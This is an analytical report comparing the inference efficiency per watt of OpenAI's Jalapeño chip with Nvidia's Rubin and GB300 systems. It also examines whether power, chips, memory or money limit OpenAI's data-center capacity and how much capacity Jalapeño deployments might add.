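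The figures published for Rubin range from about 2 to 30 times the performance of an earlier Nvidia system.

| Source and date | Model and workload | Rubin compared with | Speed per user | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July 2026 | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | GB200 with 2025 software | About 150 tokens/s | 10 times per megawatt |
| Ibarra and colleagues, July 2026 | The same | GB300 with July 2026 software | Up to 100 tokens/s | Near 2 times per megawatt |
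| Ibarra and colleagues, July 2026 | The same | GB300 with July 2026 software | About 200 tokens/s | About 4 times per megawatt |
| NVIDIA, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | GB300 | 160 tokens/s | Up to 30 times per megawatt |
| HardverFokusz.hu, September 2026 | MLPerf Inference v6.1 | GB300 | Not given | 1.95 times the speed |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | Kimi K3, agent sessions in MLPerf Endpoints | GB300 | At least 50 tokens/s | More than 10 times per kilowatt |

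CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, published the first measurements. It claimed that Rubin produces 10 times more tokens per megawatt than the GB200 did in results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues accept the figure but not the baseline, because anyone running a GB200 now would use newer software. Using results from July 2026 instead, they found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at low speeds and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second per user.

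Ibarra and colleagues also found a factor of 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, which they attributed to the GB300 reaching the end of its range. Shan and colleagues later cited the 5.4 as Rubin's lead over the GB200, but the GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second. CoreWeave's rack was itself an engineering sample, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

Nvidia's figure of "up to 30x" comes from AgentX, a test it ran itself. The results were still awaiting SemiAnalysis' review when Nvidia announced them in August. The figure is for 160 tokens per second per user on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with very long prompts. The GB300 is probably near the end of its range at that speed, as it was when OpenAI found a 104-fold lead for Jalapeño. By November, Koparkar (2026) had written for Nvidia, in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, that Rubin led on AgentX,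 but gave no numbers.

The November result on MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark with coding and business agents, is easier to examine because NVIDIA (2026) published the underlying figures.

| Kimi K3 | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Speed per user, including the wait for the first token | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
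| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt (calculated) | 410 | 37 |
| Power per accelerator (calculated) | 3.15 kW | 1.25 kW |

The ratio per kilowatt is 11. The GB300 system was handling one request per chip and the Rubin system 32, so the comparison is again between an efficient setting on one machine and a very inefficient one on the other. The required 50 tokens per second seems to be just the speed at which the GB300 performs poorly with this model. The result is still relevant because a company that wants to run Kimi K3 for agents at that speed would face the same problem.

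NVIDIA calls its power figures provisioned power in the text but operating power in a footnote, and the GB300 figure works out to less than the chip's own rating of 1.4 kilowatts. Using 2.12 kilowatts of utility power for each GB300 would raise Rubin's lead to about 19 times, with Rubin's figure unchanged. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin one. Across three models, NVIDIA reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt.

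### Why the multiples can't be chained

It is tempting to combine these figures with OpenAI's, because both sets use the GB300 as a baseline. If J, R and G stand for the throughput per watt of Jalapeño, Rubin and the GB300, then

J ÷ R = (J ÷ G) ÷ (R ÷ G)

This is valid only if G is the same number in both ratios. Dividing Rubin's 30 on AgentX by Jalapeño's lead of 1.67 at peak throughput makes Rubin 18 times better than Jalapeño. Dividing Jalapeño's 104 at the GB300's top speed by Rubin's 4 at 200 tokens per second makes Jalapeño 26 times better than Rubin. Neither result is meaningful, because the GB300's throughput per kilowatt varies a hundredfold with the speed each user gets in OpenAI's DeepSeek figures. Changing the model, the software or the definition of power can also change it.

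Gains reported as multiples can also measure different things. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* contrasts a 2.7-fold gain by Nvidia with a 3.1-fold gain by AMD. Nvidia's gain came from new software on the same chips, while AMD's came from a new generation of chips, so comparing the two gains reveals little about which company's hardware is faster.

### Jalapeño against Rubin

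Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt without speculative decoding than Rubin did with it in CoreWeave's July results. They consider the comparison fair because both chips were at an early stage, and they attribute Jalapeño's lead to faster software progress rather than better hardware.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the same firm's other figures, at least at lower speeds. Rubin and Jalapeño's results on DeepSeek R1 can each be compared with those of a GB300 running mid-2026 software at nearly the same speed per user. If the prompt lengths match, we can reasonably use those two ratios here to compare Rubin with Jalapeño. The table uses all-in utility power and counts prompt and answer tokens together.

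| Speed per user | GB300, tokens/s per kW | Rubin (estimated) | Jalapeño (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 93 tokens/s | 5,900 | About 11,800 | 5,550 to 10,000 |
| 162 to 169 tokens/s | 2,540 | 5,100 to 10,200 | 5,550 to 6,200 |

The Rubin estimates multiply the GB300 figures by 2 in the first row and by 2 to 4 in the second. OpenAI gives no Jalapeño result at 93 tokens per second, so the Jalapeño range at that speed runs from its throughput at 169 tokens per second to its peak throughput. On these numbers, Rubin does 1.2 to 2 times as much work per kilowatt as Jalapeño at the lower speed. At the higher speed, either chip could be ahead.

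Part of the disagreement may come from the power SemiAnalysis assigned to Jalapeño. If SemiAnalysis's chart assumed 1.06 kilowatts per chip instead of the 1.38 to 1.55 used here, Jalapeño's range in the first row would rise to between 8,100 and 13,000. Jalapeño would then overtake Rubin if its throughput at that speed is close to its peak. The estimate for Rubin could also be too high if the GB300 results reflect software newer than the July versions Ibarra and colleagues used.

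The case for Jalapeño is stronger at very high speeds. It reached 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding. Ibarra and colleagues give Rubin figures only up to 350 tokens per second per user, with speculative decoding, and at that speed Rubin's output has fallen to about 71 answer tokens per second per kilowatt. OpenAI forecasts a further gain of 3 to 5 times, which would widen the gap in speed, though Nvidia is also still tuning Rubin.

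So OpenAI's 1.5 to 1.9 gain per watt over GB300 does not apply to Rubin. Jalapeño may well be ahead of Rubin for fast responses, but Rubin is more likely to be ahead for bulk work at peak throughput. Testing B0 directly against a production Rubin system on AgentX, with speculative decoding on for both and power measured at the rack, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Google and AMD

There is less evidence on the other rival chips. Shan and colleagues say that, on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every Google and AMD chip they had been able to test, but they were still waiting for results from the newest chips. Google (2026) published ten results in November across its Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. These results measure how fast the chips train models, which Jalapeño can't do, so they don't help compare inference performance.

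AMD had the fastest system on DeepSeek R1 in September's MLPerf round, according to HardverFokusz.hu. That system used 512 MI355X chips, while the largest GB200 and GB300 systems had 288, and the ranking doesn't account for power. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's slides included the MI355X, rated at 1,400 watts, in the comparison, but the appendix gives ratios only for Nvidia.

AMD's next chip, the MI455X, would be a closer match because it uses HBM4 memory, as Jalapeño and Rubin do. SemiAnalysis planned to add it to AgentX later in 2026. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a very difficult start to the chip's production, so it may be some time before anyone can measure it at scale.

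## Establishing whether power is what limits OpenAI

A gain in work per watt adds capacity only if the operator already uses all the power it can get. If the operator has spare power but too few chips, the same gain would cut its electricity bill but not let it serve more users. The value of Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 therefore depends on whether OpenAI is short of power or chips.

Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say the constraint is data-center power, not budget or floor space. They also quote Nvidia's statement at Hot Chips that "the data center is power limited today." Both firms have a commercial interest in that view, since Nvidia sells more efficient chips and SemiAnalysis sells research on data-center energy. But in March 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the bottleneck was memory chips and that it had been power "in the past", according to Bloomberg's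 *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026).

### What the gain is worth under different shortages

If Lightcap's answer still holds, most of Jalapeño's lead in bulk work disappears. The table shows the peak throughput from OpenAI's appendix divided by each resource that might be scarce.

| Scarce item | Jalapeño's output relative to the GB300, DeepSeek R1 (calculated) | Kimi K2.5 (calculated) |
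|---|---|---|
| Rated package power | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| All-in utility power | 1.14 to 1.28 | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| Compute dies | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Packages | 0.83 | 0.77 |

A Jalapeño has about four fifths as much memory as a GB300 and does about four fifths as much work, so a fixed supply of memory yields roughly the same output from either chip. The two use different generations of memory, so a shortage might not affect both equally. Jalapeño still leads per compute die, but it needs TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's Rubin also needs. On all these measures, Jalapeño compares better with the GB300 when users need faster responses.

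Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the difficulty with power is connecting new data centers and power plants to the grid. The United States is not running out of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the result in October 2025, when he said chips could sit in inventory because he had no "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, to plug them into. Tunguz collects this and similar remarks in *What if we run out of capacity*.

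A per-watt gain helps OpenAI about as much whether it is waiting for a transformer, a turbine or a finished building. Each delay leaves it with fewer megawatts ready to use, and a more efficient chip does more computing with the megawatts it has.

### Contracted, built and operating capacity

OpenAI's announcements mostly count contracted capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States and had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specified that this capacity was under signed contracts. Amazon accounts for 2 gigawatts of the recent additions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

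In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio. The 10 gigawatts in the headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032.

The operating total is far smaller, at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the latest figure OpenAI has published. Its chief financial officer disclosed the figure in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023 and 0.6 for the end of 2024. OpenAI rents nearly all of this capacity.

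The 1.9 gigawatts is probably IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives that reading a 90 percent chance. After allowing for rounding and other errors, its range is 1.44 to 2.29 gigawatts.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that its largest site, in Texas, had 824 megawatts of IT power on 1 November 2026, up from 206 at the end of 2025. Adding that increase to the 1.9 gigawatts gives about 2.5 gigawatts, assuming OpenAI kept everything it was renting. The actual total is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out whatever Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and others added during the year.

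OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of the last two years, and another tripling would give a higher estimate of 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, which is consistent with tripling capacity if prices stayed the same. But reaching 5.7 gigawatts would require adding 3.8 gigawatts in a year. Abilene supplied about 0.6 gigawatts of that, and the remaining 3.2 would be three times the capacity of the largest AI data center now running.

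Even the Abilene figure is partly an inference. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated dates for the last two from the pace of the earlier ones. Such estimates can be premature. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, counted four buildings as operating, but the November page counts only two until late May.

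Stargate is OpenAI's name for its data-center program. The April report covered seven American sites and gave their planned capacity as total facility power, including cooling.

| Site | Planned | Main power source | Status at the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | Operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | First building due for handover in late 2026 |
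| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new generation built for the site | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some land cleared by April 2026 |

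Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects 857 megawatts of IT power at the Milam site by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the New Mexico site will reach full size in late 2028. The seven sites have a total planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, but only Abilene was running as of the latest updates.

### How power reaches a site and where it stalls

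A developer first asks the utility for a connection. Before agreeing, the grid operator has to study how the new load would change power flows across the network and whether lines or substations need upgrades. Gillett explains that operators take requests in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind less important ones.

The best long-run figures on waits for a grid connection are for power plants. Their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to an April 2025 presentation by Joachim Seel of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Gillett cites. Those figures don't apply directly to data centers, which draw power instead of supplying it. But the delays affect data centers indirectly, because a utility that can't connect new plants has less power to promise a customer who wants a gigawatt.

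Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that connection times for data centers in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Seven years is the top of a range, so the typical wait is presumably shorter. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking connection requests for a time.

Once the line reaches the site, substations lower the voltage. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation, which Epoch AI judged to be enough for the first two buildings. The other six needed a 1-gigawatt substation, which was nearly complete in January 2026 and looked finished in July.

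Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside in March 2026, when their developer, Crusoe, had originally planned to finish them. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating in late May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says they were not yet online in June. Neither explains the delay. Satellite images show chillers and turbines but not the wiring and testing inside, so the delay isn't evidence of a power shortage specifically.

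Futurism, citing Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, says that developers have delayed or canceled roughly half of the data centers due to open in the United States, and that shortages of electrical parts are among the main reasons.

Cooling takes part of the power that reaches a site. Abilene has 1.2 gigawatts of total power for 824 megawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.46, and Milam's planned ratio is 1.40. Both are well above the PUE of about 1.1 that SemiAnalysis gives for modern liquid-cooled facilities, probably because operators usually quote PUE as a yearly average, while a site in Texas needs enough power to cool its chips on the hottest afternoon. If OpenAI's 10 contracted gigawatts are total power, they would support about 7 gigawatts of computing equipment at a ratio of 1.4, so comparing 10 gigawatts with 1.9 exaggerates how much is still to come.

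### Generating power on site

OpenAI's partners have tried to avoid waiting for grid power by building their own power plants "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility connection. Cleanview counts 6.8 gigawatts of such projects for Stargate, more than for any other AI company.

The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, which can now take up to seven years to arrive. So Crusoe bought 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines for Abilene, and Texas approved its permit for a 360-megawatt plant in six days. In Shackelford County, the developer ordered more than 670 reciprocating engines totaling 2.58 gigawatts. The New Mexico site is to run on 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells.

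The results so far are mixed. Crusoe says it got Abilene's first two buildings running about 12 months after vertical construction began, the fastest that Cleanview has measured. Epoch AI dates the second building to December, three months later than Crusoe does. During the first winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline in March 2026, and Cleanview now expects the site there to miss its 2027 target.

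Amazon began building a data center for Anthropic in Indiana at about the same time as work began at Abilene. The Indiana site uses grid power and passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. Cleanview concludes that the grid was the faster option. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 second in the world at 946 megawatts, ahead of Abilene, and Shan and colleagues say that site relies heavily on its own generation. Building a power plant can therefore work, but it replaces the wait for a grid connection with the risk of delays in getting turbines, pipelines and air permits. According to Cleanview, it can also roughly double the cost of the site before any chips are installed.

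### Chips and memory

In a February 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel took a different view from his firm's August article. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) summarizes his view that power generation can grow and that chip manufacturing will be the real constraint from 2027. The two positions are compatible because the article describes the present and Patel was forecasting. But if he is right, power will limit OpenAI only briefly. His optimism about turbines is hard to reconcile with Cleanview's report that the three main makers of combined-cycle turbines plan little expansion, unless smaller engines and fuel cells can supply the missing capacity.

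The reported shortage has changed often. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that the company was out of GPUs. Nadella cited a shortage of powered buildings eight months later, Lightcap cited memory five months after that, and SemiAnalysis cited power in August 2026. These sources were describing different companies and may have had different reasons for speaking, but a shortage that changes every few months is a weak basis for valuing a chip that will run for years.

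Sales data can't show whether power is the limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI derived this gap by assuming that installation takes one or two quarters, so it would appear even if every data center were ready on time and no chips were waiting for power.

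For now, chip supply limits OpenAI's use of Jalapeño more than power does. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. Until then, OpenAI will have more power than its Jalapeños can use, and will fill most of its sites with chips from Nvidia, AMD and others.

### Money and local opposition

OpenAI's spending plans have grown, which is some evidence against a budget limit, though the plans don't show that it has the money. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and a presentation in July raised this to $856 billion while lowering the projected cash burn to $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

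Financing already matters in OpenAI's Ohio lease. Deutscher reports that Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts with its own credit. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold. The guarantee suggests that the landlord is not confident OpenAI can pay for 20 years.

OpenAI has also turned capacity down. It gave up a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts. It paused a British project over energy costs and dropped one in Norway. These decisions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants every megawatt it can find, but weaker evidence than they might seem. The Abilene expansion would have taken time to build, and Epoch AI says OpenAI moved the planned capacity to other locations. In September, Friar (2026) wrote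 in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI judges investments partly by how quickly they become productive. OpenAI could therefore be short of power today and still refuse power that arrives late or costs too much.

Local opposition has delayed some projects and could stop others. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site also faces opposition. Developers still proposed 84 new data centers of over 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026).

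EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reported that on 5 November OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates. The pledge excludes most of the capacity OpenAI has arranged, because OpenAI rents nearly all of what it uses now and SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus.

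### The search for 20 to 30 megawatt sites

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, September 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while their gigawatt projects lagged. Forty sites of 25 megawatts add up to one gigawatt, and each needs its own lease, network links and staff. A company would be unlikely to take on that work if it could get larger blocks of power soon.

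A shortage of chips or money would not easily explain the search. A 25-megawatt site holds about 11,800 GB300s at 2.12 kilowatts each, so a company short of chips would have none to put there. A company short of money would probably wait for the larger sites it has already contracted.

One good alternative explanation is that OpenAI is looking for chips as well as power, since smaller data centers often belong to cloud companies that supply both. In that case, the search wouldn't show which was scarcer. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a deal of this kind that OpenAI made in November, for 457 megawatts of capacity with AMD's MI455X chips over six years. Even so, demand for small sites while large ones run late best fits a shortage of ready power, and supports SemiAnalysis' claim for the autumn of 2026.

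### Which limit binds, and when

Until about mid-2027, the most likely limit on OpenAI's computing capacity is power that is ready to use, meaning connected, cooled space in finished buildings. Memory is a close second, and an OpenAI executive ranked it first as recently as March.

During 2027, chip supply could replace power as the main limit on OpenAI. The first buildings at Shackelford and Milam should be filling up by then, and each full-size site will need hundreds of thousands of chips at about the time Patel expects TSMC to fall short. In that case, Jalapeño's performance per watt would matter less to OpenAI than having a second source of chips, provided Jalapeño orders don't take factory capacity and memory that Nvidia would otherwise have used to supply OpenAI.

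From 2028, money and permission to build probably matter more. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in April it expected capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts within a year and 30 gigawatts by 2030. The first forecast looks out of reach, because even if OpenAI has already reached 5.7 gigawatts, it would need at least 4 more by the spring of 2027. The second requires growth of about 74 percent a year from the end of 2025, which is much slower than the recent tripling but on a much larger base. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had identified 8 of the 30 gigawatts and had another 14 in sight, which left about 8 to find, not counting the Ohio lease.

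Power always matters at an individual site because the site's power connection is hard to enlarge. Once a building is full, the main way to get more computing from it is to replace its chips with more efficient ones, regardless of what is scarce elsewhere.

A reader can look for several signs that the limit has changed.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Chips wait in storage for buildings | Ready power is still the limit |
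| Finished, powered buildings stand empty for months | Chips or memory have become the limit |
| OpenAI stops seeking small sites while demand keeps growing | Large sites are arriving on time |
| OpenAI gives up space that already has power and chips | Money or weak demand has become the limit |

OpenAI's next company-wide total for operating capacity would be the most informative figure. A total near 5.7 gigawatts for the end of 2026 would mean capacity had kept tripling despite the delays. A total closer to 2.5 gigawatts would mean growth had slowed sharply. Lack of money would be an unlikely reason for that, with spending at three times the 2025 level.

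## Working out the added capacity and the effect on electricity use

Jalapeño's first large site may be in Texas. The Information reported that OpenAI may install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data center owned by SB Energy, according to *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The 1.2-gigawatt site under discussion is near Austin, with two planned buildings of about 300 and 450 megawatts. This fits SB Energy's site in Milam County, where Epoch AI saw steel framing on the first building in March 2026. Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) but could not immediately verify it, according to Faisal.

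### One site of 300 megawatts

The number of chips depends on what the 300 megawatts covers. If it covers only the chips, at Jalapeño's rating of 700 watts each, it could run 429,000 of them, with no power left for hosts, switches or cooling. If it covers whole racks, the number falls to between 213,000 and 239,000. If it also covers cooling, the number falls to between 152,000 and 170,000, assuming Milam's planned ratio of 1.4 between total and IT power.

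The table compares each case with the same power filled with GB300s, using the peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 from OpenAI's appendix.

| What the 300 MW covers (calculated) | Jalapeños | GB300s | Jalapeño output, billion tokens/s | GB300 output, billion tokens/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated package power only | 429,000 | 214,000 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.67 |
| Complete racks | 213,000 to 239,000 | 154,000 to 159,000 | 2.9 to 3.3 | 2.5 to 2.6 | 1.15 to 1.25 |
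| Racks and cooling | 152,000 to 170,000 | 110,000 to 113,000 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.15 to 1.25 |

The first row can't describe a working data center. We can't choose between the other two without knowing whether the reported 300 megawatts includes cooling, but the ratio is the same either way. At the upper end of the second row, the building could handle about 360,000 requests a second of the kind OpenAI tested, compared with 290,000 on GB300s. Both figures assume that every chip always runs at its peak, which doesn't happen in a real service.

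On DeepSeek, 300 megawatts of Jalapeño racks would do as much work as 345 to 375 megawatts of GB300 racks, and on Kimi K2.5 as much as 318 to 345 megawatts. The headline ratios would imply 500 and 460 megawatts, respectively.

Turning on speculative decoding for the GB300 alone lowers the rack-level ratio on DeepSeek to between 1.03 and 1.12. The revised B0 silicon, which OpenAI would presumably install in volume, should raise that ratio by 11 to 25 percent. Together, these adjustments give a range of about 1.1 to 1.4, so 1.3 is a reasonable, slightly generous estimate for bulk work.

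Jalapeño's estimated advantage is larger when responses are fast. At about 165 tokens a second per user, it does an estimated 2.2 to 2.4 times as much work per utility kilowatt as the GB300, so 300 megawatts of Jalapeño would do the work of roughly 700 megawatts of GB300s. Friar writes that having its own chip helps OpenAI "match each workload to the strongest system". If OpenAI sends Jalapeño mostly requests that need fast answers, the site could add considerably more capacity than estimated from the bulk figures.

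### From one site to the whole fleet

Suppose a company runs its whole fleet on GB300s and then moves a share f of its power to chips that do g times as much work per watt. The remaining power, 1 − f, produces what it did before. Relative to the original output, the total is

output = 1 − f + f × g

which is the same as 1 + f × (g − 1). In an assumed fleet of 3 gigawatts, 300 megawatts is a tenth of the power. A gain of 1.3 then adds 3 percent to total output, and a gain of 1.67 adds about 7 percent.

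OpenAI's actual capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and estimates for the end of 2026 range from about 2.5 to 5.7 gigawatts. The next table repeats the calculation for those capacities.

| Fleet | Share of power in 300 MW | Added output at g = 1.1 | At g = 1.3 | At g = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GW | 15.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 GW | 12.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| 3.0 GW | 10.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
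| 5.7 GW | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The top row is a useful benchmark, but OpenAI's fleet is already larger than that row assumes. The last row will probably be more accurate by the time a building in Texas is full of Jalapeño chips. The fleet figures most likely count only the power that reaches computing equipment, so if the 300 megawatts includes cooling, the addition in every row shrinks by about 29 percent.

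Real fleets also contain older chips. If the rest of the fleet averages half the GB300's work per watt, total output is lower, so the same extra tokens are a larger percentage of it. In the 3-gigawatt example, choosing Jalapeño over the GB300 for the new site would then add 5.5 percent to the fleet's output at a gain of 1.3.

Jalapeño can't take over the power that OpenAI uses to train models, so f can't exceed the share of the fleet that does inference. Suppose that share is half. The 300 megawatts is then a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts used for inference, and a gain of 1.3 adds 6 percent to inference capacity but only 3 percent to the capacity of the whole fleet. Even moving all inference to Jalapeño would add only 15 percent overall. The division between training and inference isn't quite exact, because reinforcement learning has a model generate many answers before it learns from them,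 and an inference chip might do that part.

### What would have filled the building instead

The formula assumes that OpenAI could have filled the same building with GB300s, which is doubtful for a site that opens in late 2027 or 2028.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin is the more likely alternative. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that Jalapeño is "actually comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs in running OpenAI workloads". Tan's company sells the chip, so he has no reason to understate its performance. If the two are also comparable per watt, g is 1 and choosing Jalapeño adds no capacity. If Rubin does 1.2 to 2 times as much bulk work per kilowatt, as the public results at about 93 tokens per second per user suggest, filling a tenth of the fleet with Jalapeños would reduce OpenAI's potential output by 2 to 5 percent.

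If OpenAI instead can't get enough chips from Nvidia, the building would stand empty without Jalapeños, so all the computing they do is extra. A fleet of 2.7 gigawatts would gain 14 percent in capacity from the additional 300 megawatts if g is 1.3, and 19 percent if g is 1.67. Most of that gain doesn't depend on Jalapeño's advantage per watt, since the chips would add 11 percent even without one.

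There is some evidence of a shortage. In *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* ("Report: OpenAI expects $750 billion of compute spending by 2030"), 鲍 and 张 write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently said supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand. They also relay a September 2026 report in which an unnamed source said OpenAI was still very short of computing capacity. But some Jalapeños may replace Nvidia chips that OpenAI would otherwise have received.

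I think what would otherwise have filled the building matters more than the exact value of g. Raising g from 1.3 to 1.67 changes the added capacity in a 3-gigawatt fleet by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the assumption about what would otherwise have filled the building can turn a small loss into a gain of 14 percent.

### When the chips arrive

When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026, Tan spoke of gigawatt-scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners "beginning in 2026". By August the plans for that year were more modest. Shan and colleagues wrote that the chip had yet to generate its first token in production and that the next goal was 100 megawatts. OpenAI was also collecting reliability data with its data-center partners through January and trying to shorten the time between a rack's delivery and its installation.

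Based on rack power, 100 megawatts can run 71,000 to 80,000 Jalapeño chips. If they deliver 1.3 times the GB300's output per watt, they would raise the output of a 3-gigawatt fleet by about 1 percent. Shan and colleagues expect the remaining obstacles to be mostly physical, such as how many chips OpenAI can get and how well it can operate and monitor the sites.

Broadcom gives a much larger figure for the following year. In Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's September 2026 earnings call, Tan says Jalapeño is on track for a "planned deployment of 1.3 gigawatts in 2027". He later specifies that he means fiscal years. Broadcom's third quarter ended on 2 August, according to CRN, so its fiscal 2027 runs from about November 2026 through October 2027.

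At rack power, 1.3 gigawatts would take between 920,000 and 1.03 million chips. That is hard to reconcile with the other reported timing. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output at the end of the calendar year, and Faisal relays a report that large shipments will not begin until late 2027. Much of that output could come after Broadcom's fiscal year closes. To deliver the million chips within the fiscal year, Broadcom would have to ship most of them between about August and October.

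Chips also ship before they are deployed. Tan told analysts he sometimes wonders whether customers will put the chips to use on time, because they first need a finished building with power. He counted about 30 gigawatts of demand from Broadcom's customers over fiscal 2027 and 2028 but said the revenue forecast did not require all of it to be running by then. The 1.3 gigawatts is therefore better read as a plan for chip shipments, with the working capacity following some months later.

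Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI runs an average of 100 megawatts of Jalapeños during the first nine months of 2027 and 700 megawatts during the last three, for a yearly average of 250 megawatts. OpenAI's 2030 target implies growth of 74 percent a year, which would take its fleet from 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 5.8 a year later. Jalapeño would then account for about 5.5 percent of the fleet's average power in 2027. A 1.3-fold gain per watt would raise the year's total output by 1.6 percent, and the headline 1.67-fold gain would raise it by 3.7 percent.

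The effect would be larger once all 1.3 gigawatts are running.

| Stage | Jalapeño power | Assumed fleet | Added output at g = 1.3 | At g = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next goal | 100 MW | 3.3 GW | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| SB Energy building alone | 300 MW | 5.8 GW | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Broadcom's plan for fiscal 2027 | 1.3 GW | 5.8 GW | 6.7% | 15% |

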